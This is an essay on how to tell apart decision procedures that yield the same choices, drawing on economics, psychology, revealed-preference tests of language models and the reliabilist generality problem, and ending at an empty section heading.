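If we assume the commuter is shortlisting, we can infer from her choices part of the order in which she applies her criteria. She chooses z over x when only those two are available, so something must have eliminated z before she chose x from all three. Only y could have done this, so y must beat z at the first stage. But x could beat y at either stage without changing her choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2005) note in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, that even such a simple pattern may therefore have more than one explanation.

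The cycle in her choices proves that she isn't maximising a single ranking of the routes, but it doesn't prove the assumption that she shortlists by traffic and then length. A satisficer whose search order depended on which routes were open could make the same four choices, and so could a lookup table with four entries.

### Whether the procedure matters

Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" gives the classic defence of ignoring the difference between a satisficer and a maximiser that make the same choices. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by whether it predicts what they want to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls, so a theory that assumes he knows them will predict his shots well. Friedman also argued that competition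 removes firms that stray too far from maximising profits, however they make decisions.

Friedman's view is a good answer to the common complaint that standard theory implies people are "as smart as the smartest economist" (Thaler, 2016), because it only requires them to choose as though they were.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, rely on a different premise. They hold that economic models contain claims about choices but none about the brain, so a brain scan can't refute them. *“The Case For Mindless Economics”, 10 years on* (2015) points out that they still accept that economists commonly use psychological insights as inspiration for their models.

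Econlib (2006) agrees that results in one field can't contradict a field about something else, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition. In "The Case for Mindful Economics", Colin Camerer defines economics more broadly, as the study of whatever influences choices with important consequences for things like health and wealth. On that definition, facts about attention or the brain are relevant if they help explain those choices. He draws a comparison with the theory of the firm, which improved when economists stopped treating firms as black boxes and studied how they work inside.

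Ariel Rubinstein has himself criticised neuroeconomics, but he and Yuval Salant argue that a ranking which fits someone's choices may not be her preferences, and that economic models can't leave out mental facts such as how she perceives the options. The ranking that fits the choices of the satisficer above clearly does not match her interests. Using it, we would also wrongly predict that she would keep choosing x, as a maximiser would, if a shop moved w to the front of the shelf, when in fact she would switch to w.

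Economists who side with Gul and Pesendorfer can reasonably reply that both differences can show up in further choices. An economist can rearrange the shelf, or tell the satisficer what w is worth, and see whether she switches. If the description of the menu includes the options' positions, choices are again all the evidence needed. I think this reply works for satisficing, but anyone who makes it has to accept that the original choices weren't enough, and an economist who never thought about how people search would have had no reason to record the order of the options.

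*How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

Nathan Berg and Gigerenzer criticised both camps in "As-If Behavioral Economics" (2010). Behavioural economists often claim that their models are more realistic because they add psychological terms to the utility function, such as a dislike of losses or of inequality. Berg and Gigerenzer object that these models still describe people as maximising something, and often require more calculation than the models they replace. An extra parameter can make a model fit past choices better without making it a better description of how anyone decides. They wanted economists to directly test the steps people take to reach a decision.

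Friedman's argument justifies using a maximising model to predict a satisficer's choices as long as her search order stays the same. It gives no reason to think that she uses the same decision procedure as a maximiser, and Friedman didn't need to show that she does.

### Recording provisional choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) used choices to test the steps people take in reaching a decision. They asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven operations. The experimenters knew the value of every option, but the students had to work it out.

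In the ordinary version, only the final choice counted. Across 657 choices, 22 students failed to choose the best option almost 38% of the time. The failure rate rose from 7% with 10 simple sums to 65% with 40 complicated ones. The students could have made these mistakes by stopping early, or by looking at every option and getting the arithmetic wrong.

To find out which, Caplin and colleagues gave another 76 students up to two minutes per menu and let them change their selection at any time. Payment depended on the option selected at a random moment, which the students learned only afterwards, so they had a reason to switch whenever they found a better option. The record of their successive selections is an example of process data, meaning data on how someone reached a choice.

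Satisficing predicts that people in these records will switch only to options worth more than their current selection, because they work out each option's value before moving on. For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches fitted this pattern. Satisficing also predicts that people will keep searching while their selection is worth less than some threshold and stop once it is worth more. Caplin and colleagues estimated a threshold for each kind of menu.

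| Options on the menu | Threshold, simple sums | Threshold, complicated sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue searching when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for stopping at random. A rule of searching for a fixed time described the decisions poorly. Students who found a high value straight away stopped quickly, while those who switched most took much longer.

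The arithmetic explanation also fit the data poorly. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which students look at every option but misjudge its value. With 40 complicated sums to choose from, the fitted errors had a standard deviation of $7.25, although the average option was worth only about $4. Even with errors that large, the model predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicted many more switches to worse options than the students made. The final choices provided part of this evidence, but only because the experimenters knew the true values, which economists rarely do outside a laboratory.

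The students did not solve Dean's equation exactly, and two results suggest that they used a rule of thumb instead. First, their thresholds rose with the size of the menu, although the best threshold doesn't depend on it. In the ordinary version of the experiment, the thresholds for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. If students cared only about money and the cost of looking, the equation would imply that checking a sum cost them about 32 cents on the short menu and 6 or 7 cents on the long one. Second, the two-minute version gave them a reason to lower their threshold as time passed, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

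Provisional choices don't show which options a student examined and rejected, and a single threshold for everyone leaves between a tenth and a quarter of the decisions unexplained. Other records, such as eye movements, can fill some of the gaps. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they shopped under a time limit, and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

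### Revealed-preference tests of language models

Researchers now give language models the same consistency tests they give people, many of which involve spending a budget at changing prices. Suppose a shopper has $10 a day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $8 and had $2 left, so no utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits her choices.

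The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains Sydney Afriat's theorem that a finite set of budget choices fits utility maximisation exactly when it satisfies this axiom. Many utility functions may then fit the same choices. Afriat's efficiency index measures how close someone comes to satisfying the axiom, based on how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 0.8, because shrinking both budgets to $8 is just enough. A person with no contradictions scores 1.

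People often violate the axiom over long series of choices. *GARP-EFM (2026)* reports that only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied it over 50 periods. Language models have done better on average. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT (2023)* found that GPT had higher efficiency scores than human subjects in four kinds of decision, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models (2025)* found the same for GPT and DeepSeek models in budget choices. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision.

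We can infer very little about a system's procedure from a perfect consistency score. A system that always spends half its budget on apples and half on loaves will never contradict itself, because its choices maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. Yet it only needs to halve its budget and divide each half by the price of that good, and it never compares two baskets.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. Each model had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B". A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of option i is proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ), where uᵢ is its score and τ is the temperature setting. If two options have scores of 2 and 1 and the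 temperature is 1, for example, the model picks the first option 73% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each score and picking the highest total. Economists have long used the same formula to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of scores. But the equivalence holds however the network arrives at its scores, so calling them "utilities" doesn't explain where they come from.

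The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency, and all of them were averse to risk. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an option on the menu could change its score, and so could adding a third investment clearly worse than one of the others. If the original two options had kept their scores of 2 and 1, the odds between them would have stayed at 2.7 to 1 whatever else was on the menu. The changes in score affected which option a model preferred only when it was close to indifferent.

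A model's answers can also be inconsistent when questions are asked in different ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent (2026)* found that, given the same description of a person's tastes, a model's answers about single items and about pairs of offers did not fit one dollar value per item.

We learn more about a model's procedure from the tests it fails than from those it passes. If a model gave each investment a fixed score based only on return and risk, and compared the scores, moving an investment down the menu would not affect its choices. Where Buchanan and Foster found that the move did affect them, they ruled out that procedure for that model. The model's consistent rankings can't show which of the remaining procedures it uses.

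## How psychologists tell one heuristic from another

Psychologists usually need to distinguish between procedures that lead to the same choices, because they want to explain the steps behind a choice. An economist who only wants to predict choices can often ignore the difference. Many psychologists study heuristics, which are simple decision procedures that ignore part of the available information.

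In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer and Todd built heuristics out of three rules: how to search for information, when to stop searching, and how to decide. Changing any of these rules makes a different heuristic.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. She knows whether each has an airport, an exhibition centre, a university and a major football team. Psychologists call such facts cues. A cue's validity is how often the city that has it is the larger one, among pairs where only one city has it. In this example, the validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in that order. She could use any of three strategies.

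| Strategy | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | compare the cities on one cue at a time, most valid first | at the first cue that only one city has | choose that city |
| Tallying | look up the cues in any order | after all the cues | choose the city with more cues |
| Weighted sum | look up the cues in any order | after all the cues | give each cue a weight and choose the city with the higher total |

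If she uses take-the-best and only one city has an airport, no other cue can change her answer. Psychologists therefore call the strategy noncompensatory. Tallying and the weighted sum are compensatory, because several weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one. These two strategies have the same search and stopping rules and differ only in their decision rules. The minimalist heuristic differs from take-the-best only in its search rule, which picks the next cue at random.

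### The complaint about vague heuristics

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed looser heuristics in the 1970s. People using representativeness judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Those using availability judge it by how easily examples come to mind, and those using anchoring start from some number and adjust it.

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complained that labels such as "representativeness" and "anchoring" explain too little, because Kahneman and Tversky had not specified when people use each heuristic or what steps it involves, and too much, because a researcher can find one to fit almost any result afterwards. For example, people often pay too little attention to base rates (how common something is in general), and researchers attribute this to representativeness. If people pay too much attention to them,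 researchers can say that they anchored on the base rate.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that researchers don't have to define representativeness in advance, because they can measure it. In their earlier experiments, one group read a description of a person and ranked occupations by how well the person fitted the stereotype of each. Another group ranked the same occupations by how likely the person was to have each one. A third group saw no description and ranked the occupations by how common they were. The first two rankings were nearly identical. The likelihood ranking stayed close to the stereotypes even when the experimenters warned people that such descriptions were poor guides.

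Kahneman and Tversky also compared their heuristics to the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that people see similar shapes as a group. Those rules don't predict how people will group the shapes in every picture, but they are still useful to psychologists and outlasted early attempts to model the processes behind them. Kahneman and Tversky thought it unwise to insist on process models as the main way to make progress.

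The ranking experiments are a good answer to the charge that representativeness can't be tested, since the rankings could easily have differed. But they are evidence about people's answers, not about how people reached them. One person might compare the description with an accountant she knows, and another might count the details that fit the stereotype. Both would be judging by representativeness, but the concept is too vague to determine whether they are using the same procedure. That may not matter for predicting errors, but telling procedures apart requires rules about as specific as those in the table.

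### When take-the-best and a weighted sum agree

Even precise rules can lead to identical choices. Suppose someone gives the four cues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, for example). The city that has the first cue on which the two differ therefore always gets the higher total, and take-the-best picks that city too. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, note that this holds for any weights with the same property.

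If she uses the validities as weights instead, the strategies sometimes disagree. Suppose one city has only the first cue and the other has the second and third. Take-the-best picks the first city, but the weighted sum picks the second, because 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 is greater than 0.9.

Disagreements like this are rare. Four cues make 16 kinds of city, which can be paired in 120 ways. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, used the same four weights and found that the two strategies differ on only ten pairs. They pick opposite cities in nine of these, and the weighted totals tie in the tenth. Tallying differs from take-the-best on 36 pairs, but 27 of those are ties in the tally.

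The term "weighted sum" covers many procedures, which differ in their weights. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, subtracts 0.5 from each validity, because a cue that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. This gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With these weights, a city with only the first cue beats a city with only the third and fourth by 0.4 to 0.3, whereas with the original validities it loses by 0.9 to 1.3. So two people who both add up weighted cues can choose different cities, while someone who uses weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 always makes the same choice as someone who uses take-the-best.

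Glöckner concludes that the number of people whose choices fit take-the-best is only an upper limit on the number who use it, because any of them might be computing a weighted sum. But a researcher has to estimate the weights from a limited set of choices, and the fitted sum can fail to reproduce the choices take-the-best would make. Dieckmann and colleagues cite simulations in which all the choices came from a rule that decides by the first attribute on which the options differ. Fitted weighted sums predicted these choices less well than a model that used that kind of rule. When Dieckmann and colleagues asked 142 people to rate and rank skiing jackets, a weighted sum predicted new answers better overall, but first-difference rules did better for a considerable minority of people.

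### What people look at

Process data can separate strategies that always agree. Suppose each cue has a 50% chance of distinguishing the two cities. Someone using take-the-best always looks at the first cue. She needs the second half of the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time, so on average she inspects

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 cues.

Someone who computes the full weighted sum inspects all four cues every time, even if her weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 and her choices are identical to those of someone who stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options.

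Researchers can hide each fact behind a card and record the order in which people turn the cards over. Someone using take-the-best should compare both cities on one cue before moving to the next. According to Glöckner, someone who tallies should look up everything about one city and then everything about the other. But he warns that turning over cards one at a time can change how people decide, because it stops them from forming a quick overall impression. Tracking their eyes while all the facts are visible interferes less.

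Records of search also don't show how people use what they see. Someone might read all four cues and then decide by the first alone. Someone else, adding up weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, might check the cues in order and stop once the rest couldn't change the result. If only one city has the first cue, it leads by 8 and the other can gain at most 7, so this person would stop after the first cue.

She would then look at the same cues in the same order as a user of take-the-best and make the same choices. The only difference would be that she keeps a running total. In Gigerenzer and Todd's scheme, the two people have the same search rule, stopping rules that always stop them at the same point, and decision rules that always give the same answer. Whether the running total makes hers a different procedure depends on which mental operations count as steps, the question Pylyshyn raised about basic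 operations.

### Inferring a strategy from choices

In 2003 the psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published a method for working out which strategy a person is using without recording what they look at. It starts with pairs of options for which the strategies make different predictions. Suppose a woman sees ten pairs of each of three kinds, and the validities serve as weights.

| City A has | City B has | Take-the-best | Weighted sum | Tallying | Her choices |
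|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cue 1 | cues 2 and 3 | A | B | B | A twice, B 8 times |
| cue 1 | cue 2 | A | A | toss a coin | A 6 times, B 4 times |
| cues 1 and 2 | cue 3 | A | A | A | A 9 times, B once |

No strategy fits all her choices, so the method assumes that she follows one strategy throughout but makes errors with a fixed probability ε. The best estimate of ε is the share of her choices that differ from the strategy's prediction, which is 13/30 for take-the-best and 7/30 for the weighted sum. For tallying it is 3/20, because the estimate leaves out the pairs where tallying has to guess. The method gives each answer to those pairs a probability of one half.

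The next step is to calculate how likely her choices would be if she were using each strategy. If she sees kind j of pair nⱼ times and makes mⱼ choices that match the strategy, the likelihood is

L = ∏ⱼ C(nⱼ, mⱼ) (1 − ε)^mⱼ ε^(nⱼ − mⱼ),

where C(nⱼ, mⱼ) is the number of ways to arrange the matches and ∏ means multiplying over the kinds of pair. Her choices turn out to be about 2.5 times as likely under tallying as under the weighted sum, and about 170 times as likely under tallying as under take-the-best. The method therefore classifies her as tallying, although a ratio of 2.5 is weak evidence and a careful researcher would show her more pairs.

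Counting matches would have favoured the weighted sum, which matches 23 of her 30 choices. Tallying matches 17 of the 20 choices it predicts, and random guessing would match about five of the other ten, for a total of 22. But choosing city A six times out of ten looks more like choosing at random than like preferring A and occasionally making a mistake. Glöckner reports that in Bröder and Schiffer's simulations, the method misclassified fewer than 20% of cases at error rates up to 25%.

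The assumption that people stick to one strategy may be wrong. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or “error”?*, give the example of a diner who orders the cheapest meal on some days and the best on others. His orders would look inconsistent even if he never made a mistake. The last row of the table can help separate switching from error. All three strategies choose A there, so someone who switches between them without slipping will always choose A, while someone who slips a fifth of the time will choose B about twice in ten. Davis-Stober and Brown compared both explanations on choices that Tversky collected for a 1969 paper. Some people's choices fitted a single strategy with errors best, and others fitted a mixture of strategies.

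The method can also pick only a strategy that the researcher has thought to include. Glöckner says the list should ideally be exhaustive, but accepts that this isn't possible in practice.

### Adding response times and confidence

Glöckner extended the method to strategies that lead to the same choices. Someone using take-the-best should take longer when the first cue doesn't distinguish the options, and feel less confident when she has to rely on a less valid cue. Someone who deliberately computes a full sum should take about the same time for every pair, and feel more confident when the totals are further apart. He multiplies the likelihood of a person's choices under each strategy by the likelihoods of her response times and confidence ratings, and penalises strategies with more adjustable numbers. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the three kinds of data are independent once the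 strategy is fixed.

He tested this on simulated people whose strategies he knew. Each made 60 choices. The table gives the share that each method classified correctly when the error rate was 25%.

| True strategy | Choices only | Choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
| Tallying | 79% | 94% |
| Weighted sum, deliberate or intuitive | 88% | 96% |
| Random choice | 61% | 83% |

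The "intuitive" version is a network model in which the cues strengthen or weaken each option until the network settles. It picks the same options as the deliberate version, the weighted sum, so choices can't separate the two. But it takes longer when the cues conflict, while the deliberate version predicts no difference in time. Glöckner's method reliably distinguished the two when decision times for the fastest and slowest kinds of pair differed by at least one standard deviation. When the difference was smaller, it often misclassified the intuitive version as the deliberate one.

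This extra power depends on correct predictions about timing. The woman who keeps a running total and stops early would take longer on the same pairs as someone using take-the-best, so response times alone would probably not distinguish the two.

### How often people use take-the-best

Pachur reviewed studies in which people could see all the cues on a screen, and found that the share who used a noncompensatory strategy ranged from 0% to 81%. In one of Bröder and Schiffer's experiments, 44% of people used take-the-best when they had to recall the cues from memory, but only 20% did when the cues were on the screen. One explanation is that people limit their search only when searching takes effort. But when Pachur and a colleague studied customs officers deciding which airline passengers to search, take-the-best was the better description for almost two-thirds of the officers, even though the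 passenger profiles were on a screen.

Pachur suspected that the number of cues mattered. People can tell at a glance how many objects are in a group of up to about four, but they have to count larger groups. Adding up the evidence might therefore be easy with four cues and laborious with eight.

He asked people to pick the more valuable diamond in each of 120 pairs. Half the people saw four cues and half saw eight. Within each half, some saw the same two symbols for good and bad values on every cue, while others saw a different pair for each cue. Everyone practised the symbols until they knew them. He then used both choices and response times to classify people's strategies.

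| Share using take-the-best | Four cues | Eight cues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (80 people) | 12.5% | 45% |
| Experiment 2 (160 people) | 1.25% | 10% |

In both experiments people used take-the-best more often with eight cues, while the type of symbol had no reliable effect. The size of the increase did not replicate. In the first experiment, 12 of the 20 people who saw eight cues with varied symbols used take-the-best, but in the second only 5 of 40 did. Pachur's suggested reasons for the difference include more practice, breaks between blocks, and a different pool of participants. The pairs in the second experiment were also less informative, since only 18 of the eight-cue pairs separated take-the-best from the weighted sum, compared with all 120 in the first.

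People who used a compensatory strategy did worse with eight cues than with four. In the second experiment, the median response time of those computing a weighted sum was 4.5 seconds with four cues and 13.3 seconds with eight. The typical error rate among compensatory users rose from 8% to 29%. In the first experiment, the response times of people using take-the-best hardly changed, as their stopping rule predicts, because they needed an average of 1.73 cues in the four-cue pairs and 2 in the eight-cue pairs. However, only six people across both experiments used take-the-best with four cues, so this comparison is weak.

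The number of cues doubled, but the time to compute the weighted sum almost tripled. Pachur suggests that people take in the evidence at a glance when there are four cues and count it piece by piece when there are eight. If he is right, two people whom the method classifies as using the same strategy may carry it out by different steps.

Take-the-best presents a similar problem. Pachur cites studies in which people chose as take-the-best predicts, but the cues they should have ignored still affected their response times and confidence. They had evidently kept processing cues after the first one that distinguished the options, which is where take-the-best stops.

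### One procedure with different settings?

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love questioned how separate these strategies are. They started with the puzzle of why simple heuristics sometimes predict better than linear regression, which estimates a weight for every cue from past cases. When there are few past cases, regression fits chance patterns in the data. In one dataset on house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

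Statisticians often deal with this problem by adding a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where each row of X records which option each cue favours in a past comparison, and y records which option was in fact better. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past, and the second grows with the size of the weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty represents a prior belief that the weights are near zero, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

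Parpart and colleagues also assume that we already know which direction each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become more equal. When the spread of the prior, η, is very small, the expected size of every weight is about 0.8η. Three cues favouring one option then outweigh two favouring the other, however small η is, so the model makes the same choices as tallying. They prove that take-the-best is also a limit of Bayesian inference as a prior becomes infinitely strong.

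They tested the tallying version on 20 datasets that other researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every dataset, whatever the number of training cases. They conclude that heuristics do well by approximating a strong prior that suits the environment, and that it is never best to ignore information entirely. This conclusion doesn't account for the effort of calculating. In these tests even ordinary regression beat tallying, because the models didn't have to learn the directions of the cues.

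Take-the-best and tallying make different predictions for 36 of the 120 pairs, so they are not behaviourally equivalent. One could still argue that they are one procedure if both are extreme settings of Bayesian inference. Similarly, two banks could run the same scoring program but disagree about some applicants because one requires three points and the other requires four. The banks use one procedure if the threshold is an input to the program, and two if it is part of the program.

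The proof doesn't show that people have such a setting, because Parpart and colleagues work at Marr's top level, which describes only what function is computed. The Bayesian model also reaches its choices differently from a person who tallies. However strong its prior, it has to process all the training cases and calculate the weights, while the person needs only the directions of the cues. The models approach tallying as the prior gets stronger, but none of them is identical to it. If the prior were infinitely strong, every weight would be zero and the model couldn't choose at all.

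An experiment could distinguish a single mechanism with an adjustable prior from separate heuristics by tracking how a person's choices change as she gains experience. With a single mechanism, the weights implied by her choices should move gradually away from equality, whereas with separate heuristics her choices should jump from one pattern to another. Averaging over many people could make these jumps look gradual.

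### Strategies that suit limited resources

Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, is another way to treat different heuristics as products of one principle. Researchers using it look for the procedure with the highest expected benefit after deducting for the time and mental effort it is expected to take.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, and the full weighted sum is right 80% of the time and take-the-best 78%. Using the sum earns an extra 2 cents on average but requires 4 − 1.875 = 2.125 more looks, so it is worthwhile only if each look costs less than about 0.94 cents. If a correct answer is worth $10, the limit rises to about 9.4 cents. Someone who follows this principle might use take-the-best for small decisions and the weighted sum for large ones. She would choose both strategies by the same rule but go through different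 steps in the two cases.

This approach can also make the older heuristics more specific. Lieder and Griffiths treat anchoring as a series of small adjustments that ends when another adjustment would take more effort than it is worth. This gives anchoring a stopping rule, which Gigerenzer had complained it lacked.

Researchers can't directly observe how much effort a mental step takes, however. If they choose a figure for it after seeing the results, they can make many different strategies look optimal, and Gigerenzer's objection to explanations fitted afterwards applies again. The approach also doesn't easily explain cases where prior knowledge moves people's judgements in the opposite direction from the one implied by Bayes's rule. For example, people expect a larger object to be heavier, but when they lift a large and a small object of equal weight, the small one feels heavier.

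### Learning strategies from data

Resource-rational analysis and strategy classification usually compare procedures that a researcher has already described. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar tried to avoid starting from such descriptions in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). They trained small recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six tasks where they learned from rewards. A recurrent network of this kind carries a few numbers forward from one step to the next, and these can summarise what has happened so far.

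Networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices better than standard psychological models did, and about as well as much larger networks. With so few units, a researcher can plot how each choice and reward changes the units' values and infer a rule from the plot. If a network needs only one unit, a single running quantity is enough to predict the subject's choices about as well as possible.

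This can reveal strategies that nobody had listed, but the networks still learn only from choices. A network that learned to imitate the woman who keeps a running total would fit a user of take-the-best equally well.

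## Sameness by reliability

A psychologist who has worked out that someone uses take-the-best can then ask how often it gives that person the right answer. Some philosophers think that a success rate of this kind determines whether the person's beliefs are justified. Alvin Goldman set out their theory, process reliabilism, in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman pointed out that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation tend to produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce true ones.

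If the success rate is what matters about a process, the reliability criterion seems a natural way to compare two systems. It doesn't require us to look inside the systems, and the systems don't have to agree on every case. But we have to decide which cases to count before we can measure a success rate.

### One belief, many success rates

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She knows what maples look like and comes to believe that there is one near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so a reliabilist has to show that it came from a reliable process. But a single belief, like a single loan refusal, has no success rate, so the reliabilist has to pick a type of process to assess.

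The events in Smith's eyes and brain belong to many types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged that a tree was a maple from the distinctive look of its leaves, which is much more reliable. She identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction was a pane of glass. To solve the generality problem, reliabilists must say which of these types determines whether her belief is justified.

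The same problem arises for AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and doctors check 1,000 of its results. One result is for a girl whose X-ray came from a portable machine.

| Type | X-rays | Correct results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| X-rays from portable machines | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Portable X-rays of children | 40 | 20 | 50% |
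| This X-ray only | 1 | 1 or 0 | 100% or 0% |

The girl's result belongs to all four types. The narrowest type is useless because its success rate only shows whether the network was right about her. The broadest type's success rate hides that the network does no better than chance on X-rays like hers.

Conee and Feldman hold that a solution must select the type by a general rule, because someone who chooses types case by case can always find one that supports the verdict she already wanted. The rule must also give plausible verdicts, and it can't rely on a hidden judgement about whether the belief is justified. For example, a theory that recognised only the types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would be reliabilist in name only. Conee and Feldman reviewed the solutions available in 1998 and called the prospects "worse than bleak".

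### Equal success rates, different errors

Even if we agree on the type, equal success rates tell us little about whether two systems work alike. Suppose two networks answer the same yes/no questions and each is right 90% of the time. Let s be the share of questions that both get wrong. Each network is then the only one to be wrong on 0.1 − s of the questions. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree on

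1 − 2(0.1 − s) = 0.8 + 2s

of the questions. Since s can be anything from 0 to 0.1, they can agree on anything from 80% to 100% of cases. If their errors are independent, s is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and they agree on 82%.

In "Beyond Accuracy" (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance. If the systems are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

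E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is (O − E)/(1 − E), where O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. It is the agreement above chance divided by its maximum possible value. For two systems that are each right 90% of the time and agree on 90% of cases, it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

| Both wrong | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | −0.11 |
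| 1% | 82% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 |

These differences matter to a hospital that uses one network to check another. In the second row, both networks are wrong on the same case once in 100 cases. In the last row, this happens once in ten cases, so the second network adds nothing as a check.

Geirhos and his colleagues used the measure to compare people with convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the time. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should make mistakes on the same images. The networks' mistakes overlapped heavily, even between networks with different designs, but the overlap between networks and people was little above chance. They concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies.

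That finding applies to the networks of 2020. The following year, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks with much more training data often made errors more like those of humans, though a substantial gap remained. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos found that image generators used as classifiers made errors that were closer still to those of humans.

Error consistency is more informative than success rates, but a high score doesn't prove that two systems share a procedure. Suppose a fifth of the images are blurred, and two unrelated systems each get all the clear images right and half of the blurred ones, independently of each other. Each system is right 90% of the time. They agree on all the clear images and half the blurred ones, or 90% of the total, so their error consistency is again 0.44, entirely because the blurred images are harder for both systems.

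A low score doesn't prove that the procedures differ, either. If two copies of one program each give the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, their error consistency will be about zero.

Systems can also differ in reliability while being identical inside. In the table of X-rays, the network gets 70% of the portable X-rays right and 95% of the other 800. At a second hospital, where half the X-rays are portable, an exact copy would be right only 82.5% of the time if its accuracy on each kind stayed the same.

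A reliabilist could reply that we should compare success rates only within the right types of process, but the criterion would then depend on a solution to the generality problem.

### Everyday categories

One possible solution is to use everyday types of process, such as seeing, remembering and guessing. Conee and Feldman object that several everyday types fit the process behind Smith's belief, including visual, tree-identifying and daytime processes. They add that these types are often too broad. We can tell at a quick glance that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

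Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, replies that people may agree on a type without being told which one to use. He cites research by Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues on how people classify objects. Most people call a chair a "chair", not "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". One explanation is that we learn a lot about an object from hearing that it is a chair, such as that it has a seat and legs. Pieces of furniture have almost nothing in common, and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". Olsson expects people to classify ways of forming beliefs similarly, so that most would describe Smith as "seeing a tree".

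Olsson proposed an experiment in which one group would watch about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs and say whether each belief was justified. Another group would watch the same clips and say whether each person had formed the belief reliably. He predicted that the groups' answers would match. On his reading, Conee and Feldman should expect the second group to disagree among themselves, because they could not determine from the clips which type of process to use.

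A match would be good evidence that our everyday idea of justification is close to our everyday idea of reliability, but it would not show that the types people use are the right ones. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, distinguishes a theory of what makes beliefs justified from a theory of why people call them justified, and counts work of this kind as the second. Everyday types are also too broad to tell us whether two systems decide in the same way. A botanist and a beginner both "see a maple", though they may look for different features. Most people also have no categories for what happens inside an X-ray network.

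### Inputs and outputs

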